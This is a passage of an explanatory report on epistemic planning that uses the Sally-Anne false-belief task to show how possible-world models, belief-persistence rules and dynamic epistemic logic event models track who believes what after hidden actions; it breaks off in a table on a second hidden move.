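# Hidden actions and false beliefs: how epistemic planners track who knows what

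## Background: knowledge, belief and planning

Epistemic planning is a branch of artificial intelligence that grew out of automated planning and epistemic logic. Automated planning is the study of how a computer can find a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Epistemic logic provides a precise way to write down what each of several agents (people, robots or programs) knows or believes. An epistemic planner also searches for actions that lead to a goal, but the goal may concern what an agent knows or believes as well as where things are.

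Much of the subject concerns hidden actions, which at least one other agent does not observe when they happen. The agent who performs a hidden action knows the result, but an agent who missed it may still believe what used to be true. Psychologists have studied this situation since the 1980s by telling children a short story.

### The Sally-Anne task

The story has two characters and five steps:

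1. Sally and Anne are together in a room that contains a basket and a box, and Sally has a marble.
2. Sally puts the marble in the basket.
3. Sally goes out.
4. Anne takes the marble out of the basket and puts it in the box.
5. Sally comes back.

The experimenter then asks the child where Sally believes the marble is. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the transfer and so has a false belief. A child who answers "in the box" has given the marble's real location instead of Sally's view of it. Experimenters often ask where the marble really is as well. Bolander explains in *Seeing is Believing* that a child who had lost track of the transfer would also say that Sally believes the marble is in the basket, because the child believed it too. To pass, the child has to give different answers to the two questions.

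Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, intentions and other mental states to oneself and to others. In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first experiment in which children hear about a character who puts an object in one place and is away when somebody moves it to another. Each child heard two such stories. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, none of the children aged three to four correctly pointed to the original place in both stories, against 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Forgetting does not explain most of the errors among the four- to six-year-olds, since only about a fifth of those who erred had forgotten where the object was at first.

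Wimmer and Perner then continued the story by having the character want either to mislead a rival about where the object was or to inform a friend. Of the children who had answered correctly, 85% also worked out that he would send the friend to the old place and the rival to the new one. His lie to the rival would thus accidentally have been true.

Later researchers suspected that flawed tests had made three-year-olds look worse than they were. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies with 591 experimental conditions. In their main analysis, children up to 41 months old scored below chance, children of 44 months got half the answers right, and children from 48 months scored above chance. The youngest children repeatedly picked the object's true location, whereas confused children would have guessed and scored near chance. It made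 little difference whether the experimenter asked where the character would look, what he would think or what he would say, or whether the character was a doll or a live person. Presenting the transfer as a deliberate trick helped younger and older children about equally, so the age trend remained.

Sally and Anne come from a simplified version of the story, which Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) acted out with dolls in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* They tested 27 typically developing preschool children, 14 children with Down's syndrome and 20 autistic children, with two trials each. Of the typically developing children, 23 (85%) answered correctly on both trials, as did 12 (86%) of the children with Down's syndrome. Only 4 of the autistic children (20%) passed, although all 20 knew where the marble was and where it had been.

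The paper made the task famous as evidence that autistic children lack a theory of mind, but that general claim has not held up well. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim*, cite a series of later experiments that found no significant difference between autistic and other participants on such tasks. They also point out that children with language impairments, deaf children and blind children are more likely to fail, and that vocabulary predicts success better than an autism diagnosis does. LaCroix (2023), in *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind*, calls the whole explanation of autism by a missing theory of mind pseudoscience. *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in ‘theory of mind’?*, a reply to the published version of LaCroix's paper, cites the many meta-analyses in which autistic people do worse on average. Many autistic people can still pass despite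 a lower average, so the main remaining dispute is how much of the difference comes from language, which a sample of 20 children is too small to settle.

### Possible worlds and arrows

Logicians represent an agent's beliefs by the possibilities the agent leaves open. A possible world is one complete way things might be, as far as some agent can tell. Each agent has an accessibility relation, drawn as arrows from a world to the worlds the agent considers possible there. One world is marked as the actual world. The worlds, the accessibility relations and the marked world together form an epistemic state.

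Bolander draws two epistemic states for the Sally-Anne story. Here $t$ stands for "the marble is in the basket" and $x$ for "the marble is in the box". The state before the transfer has a single world, in which $t$ is true. Sally and Anne each have an arrow from this world back to itself, which means that neither considers any other world possible.

After the transfer the drawing needs two worlds:

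| World | True there | Anne's arrow leads to | Sally's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_0$ (actual) | $x$ | $w_0$ | $w_1$ |
| $w_1$ | $t$ | $w_1$ | $w_1$ |

In the actual world the marble is in the box, and Anne's arrow loops back to that world. Sally's arrow points to $w_1$, where the marble is still in the basket. Although $w_1$ no longer matches the room, the drawing includes it because Sally believes it is the actual world. Anne has an arrow at $w_1$ because Sally also has beliefs about what Anne believes.

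The rule for reading beliefs off such a drawing is short. Agent $i$ believes $p$ at a world, written $B_i\,p$, when $p$ is true at every world to which $i$'s arrows lead from there. At $w_0$ Sally's only arrow leads to a world where $t$ holds, so $B_S\,t$ is true, although $t$ itself is false. The situation after the transfer is therefore

$$x \land B_A\,x \land B_S\,t,$$

which reads: the marble is in the box, Anne believes it is in the box, and Sally believes it is in the basket.

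Because every world has arrows for every agent, the same drawing also determines second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what another agent believes. To check whether Anne believes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket, $B_A B_S\,t$, we follow Anne's arrow from $w_0$ back to $w_0$, and then Sally's to $w_1$. There $t$ is true, so the formula holds, and Anne is right about Sally. To check $B_S B_A\,t$, we follow Sally's arrow from $w_0$ to $w_1$ and then Anne's from there. This formula also holds, so Sally believes that Anne, too, believes the marble is in the basket. She is wrong about Anne as well as about the marble. Chains of any length work the same way.

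Psychologists count levels a little differently because they leave out the child who answers. The child says where Sally thinks the marble is in a first-order task, and what Sally thinks Anne thinks in a second-order task.

A group has common belief in $p$ when everyone in it believes $p$, everyone believes that everyone believes $p$, and so on without end. In the drawing, this means that $p$ is true at every world reachable by a chain of the group's arrows. Before the transfer, Sally and Anne have common belief that the marble is in the basket. Afterwards they have no common belief about which container holds it, but they still have common belief that it is in one of the two.

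### How knowledge differs from belief

Knowledge follows the same rule as belief, so $K_i\,p$ is true at a world when $p$ holds at every world agent $i$ considers possible there. For knowledge, however, the arrows must be reflexive, which means that every world has an arrow to itself. The actual world is then always among those the agent considers possible, so whatever the agent knows must be true there. Belief does not have to meet this condition. Sally can be wrong because she has no arrow from $w_0$ to itself. Bolander traces the point to the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, whose *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) founded the modern subject and treated reflexivity as the only difference between knowledge and belief.

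Computer scientists usually work with a standard logic for each notion, S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief. In plain words, KD45 puts these conditions on an agent:

- The agent believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs (K).
- Its beliefs are consistent, because at least one arrow leaves every world (D).
- If it believes something, it believes that it believes it (4).
- If it does not believe something, it believes that it does not (5).

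K is an idealisation, since no one draws every consequence of what they believe. D requires every agent to have at least one arrow from every world. An agent with no arrows from some world would consider no worlds possible there, so every statement, even a contradiction, would count as true at all of them and the agent would believe it.

S5 keeps these conditions and adds the loops. Each agent's arrows then divide the worlds into groups, and in any world the agent considers possible exactly the worlds in that world's group. In KD45, an agent's arrows also lead into such a group, but the actual world may lie outside it. After the transfer, Sally's group contains only $w_1$.

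S5 is too strong for an agent in Sally's position. Condition 5, applied to knowledge, requires that an agent who does not know something knows that it does not. Sally does not know that the marble is in the basket, since it isn't there, but she would say she did if asked. *Mental files theory of mind* reports a study of almost the same question, in which 129 children heard a transfer story about a boy called Max and had to say how he would answer "Do you know where the marble is?" The correct answer was yes. Twenty-seven children, with a mean age of 51 months, failed a simpler question about where Max would say the marble was. Seventy, with a mean age of 67 months, got that question right at least once but failed the one about whether Max would say he knew. The 32 who passed both had a mean age of 74 months.

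The missing loop also decides whether one agent can attribute an error to another. Hintikka observed that knowledge is transmissible: if Anne knows that Sally knows $p$, then Anne knows $p$. The proof takes one step. At every world Anne considers possible, Sally knows $p$, and since knowledge is true, $p$ holds at that world. For belief the step fails, and the Sally-Anne task depends on its failing. Writing $c$ for the child, Bolander's description of a child who passes amounts to

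$$B_c\,x \land B_c B_S\,t.$$

The child believes that the marble is in the box and that Sally believes it is in the basket. If belief were transmissible, the child would also have to believe that the marble is in the basket, and so that it is in two places at once.

Bolander also considers the converse rule, that whatever the child believes, the child believes Sally believes too. From $B_c\,x$ this rule gives $B_c B_S\,x$. If $B_c B_S\,t$ also held, the child would attribute contradictory beliefs to Sally, which consistency excludes. A child who reasons by the rule therefore cannot pass the test, and will say that Sally believes the marble is in the box. Bolander offers the rule as a possible formal account of autism. Given the problems with the autism findings, it better fits the three-year-olds studied by Wellman and colleagues, who typically give this wrong answer.

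### From classical planning to epistemic planning

Classical planning does not represent beliefs. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) gives the example of a father whose present for his daughter is waiting at the post office. A state describes how things are at one moment. Initially, the father is at home and the unwrapped present is at the post office. An action has a precondition, which must hold before anyone can carry it out, and an effect, which changes the state. Wrapping requires that the father has the present. The goal is a condition on the final state, here that he is at home with the present wrapped. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal holds. The father can go to the post office, pick up the present, go home and wrap it. This four-action plan is easy to find, but the number of states can grow exponentially.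 If each of $n$ parcels may be at the post office or at home, there are $2^n$ arrangements, so practical planners try to explore as few states as they can.

Classical planning assumes that the planner sees the whole state. If there are two post offices and the father does not know which one has the parcel, the planner has to replace the single state with a set of possible states, one for each post office. The father knows only what is true in both. Planners have long used such sets, called belief states. But a belief state records only one agent's uncertainty. If the father does not want his daughter to find out about the present, the planner also has to represent what she knows, and perhaps what she knows about him.

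An epistemic planner meets this need by replacing each state with an epistemic state and allowing formulas with $K$ and $B$ in the goal. Suppose Anne wants the marble in the box without Sally noticing, so her goal is $x \land B_S\,t$. For a classical planner, the transfer is a single action with the same effect whenever Anne performs it, but for an epistemic planner the timing matters. If Anne moves the marble in front of Sally, the result is one world in which $x$ is true, with loops for both agents, and the goal fails. If she waits until Sally has left, the result is the state with two worlds, and the goal holds.

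*Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems* (Bolander and Andersen, 2011) introduced and named this kind of planning with dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), the logic of how actions change epistemic states. As in classical planning, there is an initial state, a set of actions, a set of goal states and a function that gives the next state, and a plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a goal state. But the states are epistemic states, and each action is an event model, which describes what might be happening according to each agent. An operation called product update combines the current state with the event model to give the next state. Bolander and Andersen proved that with one agent a computer can always determine whether a plan exists, but with several agents the search may never end if there is no plan.

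For simplicity they worked with knowledge, so the arrows in their models satisfy S5. As a result, their version of the story ends differently. Everyone in it knows that Anne could move the marble once Sally has gone. After the transfer, Sally considers two worlds possible, the actual one, where the marble is no longer in the basket, and one where it still is, so she no longer knows where the marble is but believes nothing false.

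## How an unseen change turns a true belief into a false one

In the psychologists' version of the story, Sally ends up with a false belief about where the marble is, but in Bolander and Andersen's she is only unsure. Anne moves the marble in both versions, so the difference comes from what Sally believed before she went out and what she assumed while she was away.

### When the error begins

When Sally goes out, she can no longer see the marble, but her belief about where it is remains true. When Anne moves the marble, Sally's belief stays the same but becomes false. Sally's return doesn't change this as long as she cannot see into the basket or the box, and only lets the experimenter ask where she will look.

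Sally's belief therefore becomes false when Anne moves the marble, not when Sally leaves. Leaving makes the error possible, but her belief would stay true all afternoon if Anne left the marble alone.

### What the error depends on

The false belief needs four conditions, and the story ends differently if any of them fails:

1. Sally already believes that the marble is in the basket. If she had never learned where it was, the move would leave her as ignorant as before. In *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026), a formal account of how one person works out another's beliefs, an absent belief is likewise a different result from a false one.
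2. The marble moves while Sally cannot see it. If it stays put, she remains right. If Anne moves it in front of her, she believes that it is in the box, and is right again.
3. Sally keeps her old belief. If she has forgotten where she put the marble, or no longer trusts her memory, she has no opinion about its place and so cannot be wrong about it.
4. Sally does not think that anybody has moved the marble. If she suspects that Anne may have done so, she becomes unsure, as in Bolander and Andersen's version. If she feels certain that Anne has put it in the box, she is right without having seen anything. The same certainty would make her wrong on a day when Anne had not touched it.

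The logician Torben Braüner turned the reasoning behind the correct answer into a formal proof. Braüner (2014) found that the Sally-Anne task presupposes a "principle of inertia", by which a belief lasts until the agent believes something to the contrary. *Logic in psychology*, a set of slides on this approach, has the principles as formulas. Let $t_n$ stand for "the marble is in the basket at time $n$" and $m_n$ for "somebody moves it at time $n$". For Sally, the main principles are:

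$$\mathit{See}\,\varphi \to B\,\varphi \qquad \text{(seeing leads to believing)}$$

$$B\,t_n \land \neg B\,m_n \to B\,t_{n+1} \qquad \text{(inertia)}$$

$$\neg \mathit{See}\,m_n \to \neg B\,m_n \qquad \text{(no belief in a move she did not see)}$$

Suppose Sally sees the marble in the basket at time 0 and goes out, and Anne moves it to the box at time 1. Because Sally saw the marble, $B\,t_0$ holds. She saw no move at time 0, so she believes none happened, and $B\,t_1$ holds by inertia. She did not see Anne's move at time 1, so $B\,t_2$ also holds by inertia. At time 2 she still believes that the marble is in the basket, although it is in the box.

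The proof uses only the premise that Sally saw no move, not the fact that Anne moved the marble. If Anne had left the marble alone, that premise would still hold, and the same steps would lead to the same belief, which would then be true. Sally's reasoning is equally good in both cases, and whether she is right depends only on where the marble is.

### True beliefs and mere beliefs

Sally believes the same thing before and after she walks out, so a notation that records only beliefs cannot show what changes when she leaves. Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin (2024), in *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision*, therefore track knowledge and belief together ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). They use two operators from Herzig and Perrotin (2021), *True Belief and Mere Belief About a Proposition*.

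Agent $i$ has a true belief about $p$, written $\mathit{TBA}_i\,p$, when $i$'s belief on the matter is correct:

$$\mathit{TBA}_i\,p = (p \land B_i\,p) \lor (\neg p \land B_i\,\neg p)$$

Agent $i$ has a mere belief about $p$, written $\mathit{MBA}_i\,p$, when $i$ has a belief on the matter but does not know the answer:

$$\mathit{MBA}_i\,p = (B_i\,p \land \neg K_i\,p) \lor (B_i\,\neg p \land \neg K_i\,\neg p)$$

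In the slides for a talk on the same work, Herzig (2024), *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision in a Lightweight Logic*, also calls a mere belief a "falsifiable" one. A mere belief may be true or false. The word "about" matters too, because a person with a mere belief about whether the marble is in the basket may believe that it is or that it isn't. The two operators yield four statuses:

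| Status | True belief about $p$? | Mere belief about $p$? | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | yes | no | sees whether $p$ holds, and so knows |
| Lucky belief | yes | yes | is right, but no longer sees $p$ |
| False belief | no | yes | is wrong |
| No belief | no | no | has no opinion about $p$ |

$p$ can be true or false, and each case has four statuses, which makes eight possible situations. Two operators and one fact also have eight combinations of true and false, so every combination describes a situation that can occur. An epistemic state in this system is therefore a list of which statements are true, without worlds or arrows, and planning with such lists is no harder than classical planning.

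The list still determines what the agent believes. Agent $i$ believes $p$ if $p$ is true and $i$ has a true belief about it, or if $p$ is false and $i$ has a false belief about it. If the marble is in the box and Sally has a false belief about whether it is in the basket, she believes it is in the basket.

### How an unseen change flips a belief

Engesser and colleagues add two hypotheses about how beliefs change over time. The first is that all knowledge comes from observation. In their system an agent knows whether $p$ holds exactly when it observes $p$, and while observing $p$ it sees every change in it. The second is that beliefs about unobserved facts persist. An agent who stops observing $p$ keeps believing the last value it observed until a new observation corrects it, and an agent who has never observed $p$ has no belief about it.

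The observation hypothesis gives "know" a narrower meaning than it has in everyday English. Most people would say that Sally still knows where her marble is a minute after she goes out, because she remembers, but in this system she stops knowing as soon as she stops looking. Engesser and colleagues assume that knowledge can be separated from lucky belief, though they note that philosophers debate this. The narrow meaning is useful because it marks the moment from which an agent can be wrong without noticing. A robot can rely on what it currently observes, but what it saw an hour ago may have changed.

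From the two hypotheses they derive a rule for what happens when an action changes the truth value of $p$:

- An agent who observes $p$ still observes it, and so knows the new value.
- An agent with no belief about $p$ still has none.
- An agent with a lucky belief about $p$ now has a false belief.
- An agent with a false belief about $p$ now has a lucky belief.

In their notation the rule for mere beliefs takes one line:

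$$\mathit{MBA}_i\,p \;\triangleright\; \mathit{TBA}_i\,p$$

The triangle means that if the statement on its left is true, the action flips the truth value of the statement on its right. The agent's belief stays the same but switches between correct and incorrect. The value of $\mathit{MBA}_i\,p$ does not change, because moving a marble does not affect who can see it.

In the Sally-Anne story, let $t$ again stand for "the marble is in the basket", so that $\neg t$ means it is in the box. The table follows Sally through the story and adds a second move, in which Anne puts the marble back before Sally returns:

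| After this event | $t$ | $\mathit{TBA}_S\,t$ | $\mathit{MBA}_S\,t$ | Sally's status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally puts the marble in the basket | true | true | false | observation |
| Sally goes out | true | true | true | lucky belief |
| Anne moves the marble to the box | false | false | true | false belief |
| Anne moves it back to the basket | true | true | true | lucky belief |

Sally believes $t$ in every row. When she goes out, only $\mathit{MBA}_S\,t$ changes, and each unseen move then flips both $t$ and $\mathit{TBA}_S\,t$. With two containers, her belief is therefore false after an odd number of unseen moves and true after an even number. If she comes back after the second move and reaches into the basket, she finds the marble and has no reason to think it was moved.

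A second move does not always make all of Sally's beliefs true again. Suppose there is also a drawer. Sally last saw the marble in the basket, so she believes it is in neither the box nor the drawer. Anne moves it to the box, which makes Sally wrong about the basket and the box. Anne then moves it to the drawer. Sally's belief about the box becomes true again by luck, but her belief about the drawer becomes false, and she is still wrong about the basket. The rule applies to each fact separately, so Sally is right again only about facts that have returned to the value she last saw.

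### What Anne has to know

Anne observes the marble throughout, so after the first move she knows that it is in the box ($K_A\,\neg t$). To know that Sally has a false belief ($K_A B_S\,t$), Anne also has to know that Sally believed the marble was in the basket and did not see the move. She also has to assume that Sally has kept her belief and suspects nothing.

An agent can know what she did without knowing who saw it. Suppose Anne moves the marble with her back to the door and does not know whether Sally is still there to see it. If Sally had already gone, Anne has achieved the goal from the earlier planning example, that the marble is in the box and Sally believes it is in the basket ($x \land B_S\,t$). But Anne does not know that she has succeeded. If her next step depends on Sally looking in the basket, she first has to find out whether Sally saw her.

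Suppose Anne knows that Sally is out, but came into the room after Sally left and does not know whether Sally ever saw the marble. Anne can be sure that Sally missed the move, but she cannot tell whether Sally has a false belief about where the marble is or no belief at all.

Engesser and colleagues represent Anne's view of Sally by nesting the operators. If Anne observes both $\mathit{MBA}_S\,t$ and $\mathit{TBA}_S\,t$ when she moves the marble, she can follow Sally's belief as it turns from lucky to false. But their system cannot describe an Anne who came in late and doesn't know what Sally believes. To observe that Sally is not observing the marble, Anne must observe both statements, and she can then tell from their values whether Sally's belief is lucky, false or absent. They acknowledge that this assumption is too strong in general.

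Anne can also be wrong about whether Sally is watching. If Sally looks in through a window without Anne noticing, for example, Anne will think Sally has a false belief when Sally knows the truth.

Language models sometimes make the same mistake as many three-year-olds and answer with the marble's real position. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "omniscient-state bias" because the model treats an absent character as knowing everything in the story.

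### How long an unobserved belief lasts

Sally stays mistaken only as long as she keeps her belief. The assumption that beliefs persist is old in artificial intelligence. In *Agent-oriented programming*, Shoham (1993) assumed that artificial agents have perfect memory of their beliefs and complete faith in them, and give one up only when they learn a fact that contradicts it. He assumed that the absence of a belief persists too, so an agent with no opinion forms one only by learning something. He defended this as common sense, since it would be hard to rely on agents whose beliefs came and went without cause, but he called it a strong condition.

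Engesser and colleagues also call their hypothesis strong, because people usually become less sure over time of things they no longer observe. To make the account more realistic, they suggest adding forgetting, deadlines after which a belief turns into ignorance, or degrees of belief. Herzig (2019), in *Multiagent epistemic planning*, had already listed an "expiry date" for beliefs as an unsolved problem in the field. In his example, an agent sees that the light in a room is on and then leaves. The agent presumably still believes the light is on a minute later, but it is much less clear what the agent believes the next morning.

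In the Sally-Anne story, suppose Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket expires ten minutes after she last saw it there. If Anne moves the marble after four minutes, Sally is right until then, wrong for the next six minutes, and then has no belief about where it is. If Anne waits twelve minutes, Sally is never wrong. Whether Sally ever holds a false belief now depends on when Anne acts, and Anne can predict where Sally will look only if she knows how long Sally's beliefs last. If the model also uses degrees of belief, and Sally's confidence falls gradually from 95% to 60%, the modeller has to choose the level below which she no longer counts as believing that the marble is in the basket.

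Planners and other systems that track beliefs still commonly assume persistence. Lei and colleagues use this assumption in RecToM, a method that helps language models answer questions about who believes what. RecToM keeps a character's previous belief unless the character observed something relevant. With GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, it answered every question correctly on Hi-ToM, a set of test stories with up to four levels of belief about belief. The correct answers to these stories depend on persistence, as the answer "in the basket" does for Sally. The perfect score shows that RecToM applies the assumption reliably, but it is not evidence of how long people's beliefs last. According to the abstract of *Being Deceived*, four well-known second-order tasks from psychology also depend on persistence, and each contains a first-order false belief like Sally's.

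Persistence is a reasonable assumption for a marble left in a basket for a few minutes, but not for things that move by themselves. Hu, Li and Xu (2024), in *Beyond Static Assumptions*, give the examples of a falling ball and of a pedestrian who steps out of a driver's sight behind a truck. A driver who believed the pedestrian was still where they were last visible would be making a dangerous mistake. In the paper's model, an agent uses past observations to predict the present value of something it can no longer see.

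Their worked example has three agents and a secret number that rises by one at every step. Agent $a$ truthfully announces that it is 4 at step 1 and 6 at step 3. Agent $c$ then leaves the room. At step 6, when the number is 9, $a$ lies to $b$, who stayed, saying that it is 7. At step 7 the number is 10. Under simple persistence, $c$ would still believe 6, the last value it heard. In the model, $c$ continues the pattern and arrives at the correct value, 10. Because of the lie, $b$ draws a line through the announcements of 6 and 7 and wrongly arrives at about 7.3.

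When agents make predictions in this way, an unseen change no longer has to make a true belief false. The number changes at every step after $c$ leaves, but $c$ remains right because the number changes as $c$ expects. If it stopped rising, $c$ would be wrong at the next step, even though the number had not changed. An absent agent's belief becomes false when the thing it is about no longer behaves as the agent expects. Sally expects the marble to stay in the basket, so her belief becomes false when Anne picks it up.

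## Computing the effect of a hidden action with event models

The rule that turns a lucky belief into a false one tracks only one belief about one fact. Dynamic epistemic logic computes the whole epistemic state that results from an action, including everyone's beliefs about everyone else's beliefs. It can do this because an event model describes an action the way an epistemic state describes a situation, with events in place of worlds.

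### What an event model contains

An event model has four parts:

1. A finite set of events, one of which is the actual event.
2. A precondition for each event, a formula that must be true in a world for the event to happen there.
3. A postcondition for each event, which lists the facts that the event makes true or false.
4. For each agent, arrows from every event to the events that the agent thinks may be happening.

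The symbol $\top$ stands for a formula that is always true. As a precondition it means the event can happen anywhere, and as a postcondition it means the event changes nothing.

In Bolander's version of the Sally-Anne story, Anne's transfer of the marble needs two events. As before, $t$ means that the marble is in the basket and $x$ that it is in the box.

| Event | Precondition | Postcondition | Anne's arrow leads to | Sally's arrow leads to |
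|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_0$: transfer (actual) | $\top$ | $\neg t \land x$ | $e_0$ | $e_1$ |
| $e_1$: nothing happens | $\top$ | $\top$ | $e_1$ | $e_1$ |

Anne's arrow at $e_0$ is a loop because she sees what she is doing. Sally's arrow from $e_0$ leads to $e_1$ because she is an oblivious agent, one who does not observe an action and believes that nothing happened. Anne also has an arrow at $e_1$ because Sally has beliefs about what Anne thinks is happening.

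Baltag, Moss and Solecki gave actions the same structure as states in *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions* (1999; conference version 1998). Earlier logicians had dealt with announcements to everyone or to groups cut off from one another. The new models also covered lies, unfounded suspicions and messages that an outsider partly overhears. Their events had only preconditions, so an action could change what people believed about a marble but could not move it. The paper left out changes of fact for simplicity and sketched how to add them. In *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change* (2018), van Ditmarsch and Kooi confirm that the sketch works. They take their definition of postconditions, which lets one event change several facts at once, from a 2004 report by Jan van Eijck.

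### The three clauses of product update

In the state that product update produces, each world is a pair $(w, e)$, which stands for the situation after event $e$ has happened in world $w$. Three clauses determine the new state:

1. Worlds: the pair $(w, e)$ is in the new state if the precondition of $e$ is true at $w$.
2. Facts: $p$ is true at $(w, e)$ if the postcondition of $e$ makes it true, or if $p$ was true at $w$ and the postcondition does not make it false.
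3. Arrows: agent $i$ has an arrow from $(w, e)$ to $(v, f)$ if $i$ has an arrow from $w$ to $v$ and also one from $e$ to $f$.

The new actual world is the pair of the old actual world and the actual event. If the actual event's precondition is false at the old actual world, the action cannot take place.

Under the clause on facts, a fact keeps its value unless the event changes it, but there is no such clause for beliefs. In the Sally-Anne story, Sally's beliefs persist because the event "nothing happens" copies the worlds she considered possible into the new state with their facts unchanged. Her arrows then lead to these copies, so she keeps her earlier beliefs.

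The clause on arrows treats an agent's uncertainty about the world as independent of its uncertainty about the action. The one exception Baltag and colleagues allow is that preconditions remove any pairing of a world and an event that could not occur together.

### Anne's transfer, step by step

Before the transfer there is one world, $v$, where $t$ is true. Sally and Anne each have a loop at $v$. The transfer updates this model as follows.

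- Worlds: both events have the precondition $\top$, so both pairs, $(v, e_0)$ and $(v, e_1)$, are in the new state. The actual world is $(v, e_0)$.
- Facts: at $(v, e_0)$ the postcondition makes $t$ false and $x$ true, so the marble is in the box. At $(v, e_1)$ nothing changes, so it is still in the basket.
- Anne's arrows: she has loops at $v$, $e_0$ and $e_1$, so she has a loop at each pair. She has no arrow between the pairs because she has none between the events.
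- Sally's arrows: she has a loop at $v$ and an arrow from $e_0$ to $e_1$, so she has an arrow from $(v, e_0)$ to $(v, e_1)$. She has no loop at $(v, e_0)$ because she has none at $e_0$. At $(v, e_1)$ she does have a loop.

This is the state with two worlds from the beginning of the report, with $(v, e_0)$ as $w_0$ and $(v, e_1)$ as $w_1$. As before, Anne believes that the marble is in the box, Sally believes that it is in the basket, and Anne is right about what Sally believes:

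$$x \land B_A\,x \land B_S\,t \land B_A B_S\,t$$

The other steps of the story need only one event each, with a loop for both agents, because both notice what happens. Updating with a single event that everyone sees and that can happen in any world adds no worlds. Bolander adds a fact for "Sally is in the room", which becomes false when she leaves. When she returns, it becomes true again at both $w_0$ and $w_1$, and her arrow still leads to $w_1$. Sally and Anne now agree that Sally is in the room but disagree about where the marble is.

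### What the modeller has to supply

Bolander himself raises the objection that the modeller may seem to have put in Sally's error by hand, since the event model already contains her belief that nothing is happening. It takes ingenuity to get from "Anne transfers the marble to the box" to these two events with these arrows, and the same event model still gives Sally a false belief if she stays in the room. His remedy is to let the arrows depend on who is watching in the current state.

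Van Ditmarsch and Kooi prove that for nearly any two finite epistemic states, there is an event model that turns one into the other. The main exception is an agent who starts with contradictory beliefs, which no update can repair. They see their result as a weakness as well as a strength, because the current state then places no limits on what can come next. A planner has such limits only because it is given a fixed list of actions.

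Even when the modeller has fixed the action, its effect depends on the state before it. Suppose Sally never saw where the marble was. The starting state has two worlds, one with the marble in the basket and one with it in the box, and Sally has arrows from each to both. After Anne moves the marble, Sally's arrows lead to the "nothing happens" copies of these two worlds. The marble is in the basket in one copy and in the box in the other, so Sally is as unsure as before and has no false belief about where it is.

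Anne may also have come in late, so that she doesn't know whether Sally saw the marble. The lists of true and mere beliefs could not describe this case, but a state with three worlds can:

- In $u_1$, the actual world, the marble is in the basket and Sally believes that it is.
- In $u_2$, the marble is in the basket, but Sally considers $u_2$ and $u_3$ possible.
- In $u_3$, the marble is in the box.

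Anne sees the marble but cannot tell $u_1$ from $u_2$. After the transfer, her arrows from the actual world lead to $(u_1, e_0)$ and $(u_2, e_0)$. The marble is in the box in both worlds, so she knows where it is. In the first, Sally believes it is in the basket, but in the second she has no opinion, so $B_A B_S\,t$ is false even though Sally actually has a false belief.

### Private announcements and private changes of fact

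Anne's transfer is a private assignment, an action that changes a fact while some agents watch and the others believe that nothing happened. In a private announcement, some agents learn that a formula is true and the others believe that nothing happened. Bolander's event models for the two differ only in whether the formula is the precondition of the actual event, as in an announcement, or its postcondition, as in an assignment. An announcement therefore removes worlds from the insiders' view, while an assignment changes what is true in them.

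In an example from Van Ditmarsch and Kooi, Anne shakes a cup with a coin in it and turns it upside down on the table. The coin shows heads, but neither she nor Bill can see it, so the state has a heads world and a tails world, and each player has arrows from each world to both. Anne then looks under the cup without Bill noticing. The event model has two events, "Anne sees heads" and "nothing happens". The first has the precondition that the coin shows heads, so it cannot pair with the tails world, and three of the four possible pairs remain. From the pair in which Anne saw heads, her only arrow leads back to that pair, while Bill's arrows lead to the two pairs in which nothing happened. Bill is therefore still unsure about the coin, and he falsely believes that Anne is unsure too.

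Now suppose that both players have seen heads and Anne secretly turns the coin over. The update removes no pairs, and Bill is now wrong about the coin itself. A truthful private announcement can never make a true belief about the coin false, because the coin stays as it is, the outsiders' beliefs about it do not change, and the insiders only rule out possibilities. It can, however, make beliefs about other people's beliefs false. It can also leave an agent with no possible worlds if the agent believed the opposite of what was announced. A private assignment cannot do this because neither of its events has a restrictive precondition.

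The main example in Baltag and colleagues' paper shows how extensive such an error can be even when no fact changes. Three children, A, B and C, can see one another's faces but not their own. They know that at least one face is dirty, which leaves seven possible worlds, one for each combination of clean and dirty faces. A and B are dirty and C is clean. While C is asleep, A and B tell each other that they do not know whether their own faces are dirty. A can now reason that if his face were clean, B would have seen two clean faces and known that hers was dirty. His face must therefore be dirty, and B works out the same about hers. When C wakes up, she still believes that neither A nor B knows whether their own face is dirty.

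The event "A and B tell each other" cannot happen in the two worlds where only A or only B is dirty, because that child would have known it was dirty. The event therefore pairs with the other five worlds, and "nothing happens" pairs with all seven, for a total of twelve pairs.

An action can change a fact in a way that depends on its current value. If Bill turns the coin over without looking, heads becomes tails and tails becomes heads. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi handle this by letting a postcondition give a fact the value that some formula had before the event, so "heads" takes the value of "not heads". They also prove that events which only make facts true or false can produce the same effects. For the coin, two such events are enough, one that can happen only if the coin shows heads and makes it tails, and one that does the reverse. Independent changes to two facts may need four events, and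 Bolander notes that the number can grow exponentially.

### A second hidden action

Suppose that Sally is still out and Anne moves the marble again, from the box to a drawer. Let $d$ stand for "the marble is in the drawer". The event model has the same shape as before. The actual event, $f_0$, makes $d$ true and both $t$ and $x$ false, and $f_1$ is "nothing happens". With two worlds and two events there are four pairs:

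| Pair | Where the marble is | Anne's arrow leads to | Sally's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(w_0, f_0)$ (actual) | drawer | $(w_0, f_0)$ | $(w_1, f_1)$ |
| $(w_0, f_1)$ | box | $(w_0, f_1)$ | $(w_1, f_1)$ |
| $(w_1, f_0)$ | drawer | $(w_1, f_0)$ | $(w_1, f_1)$ |
| $(w_1, f_1)$ | basket | $(w_1, f_1)$ | $(w_1, f_1)$ |

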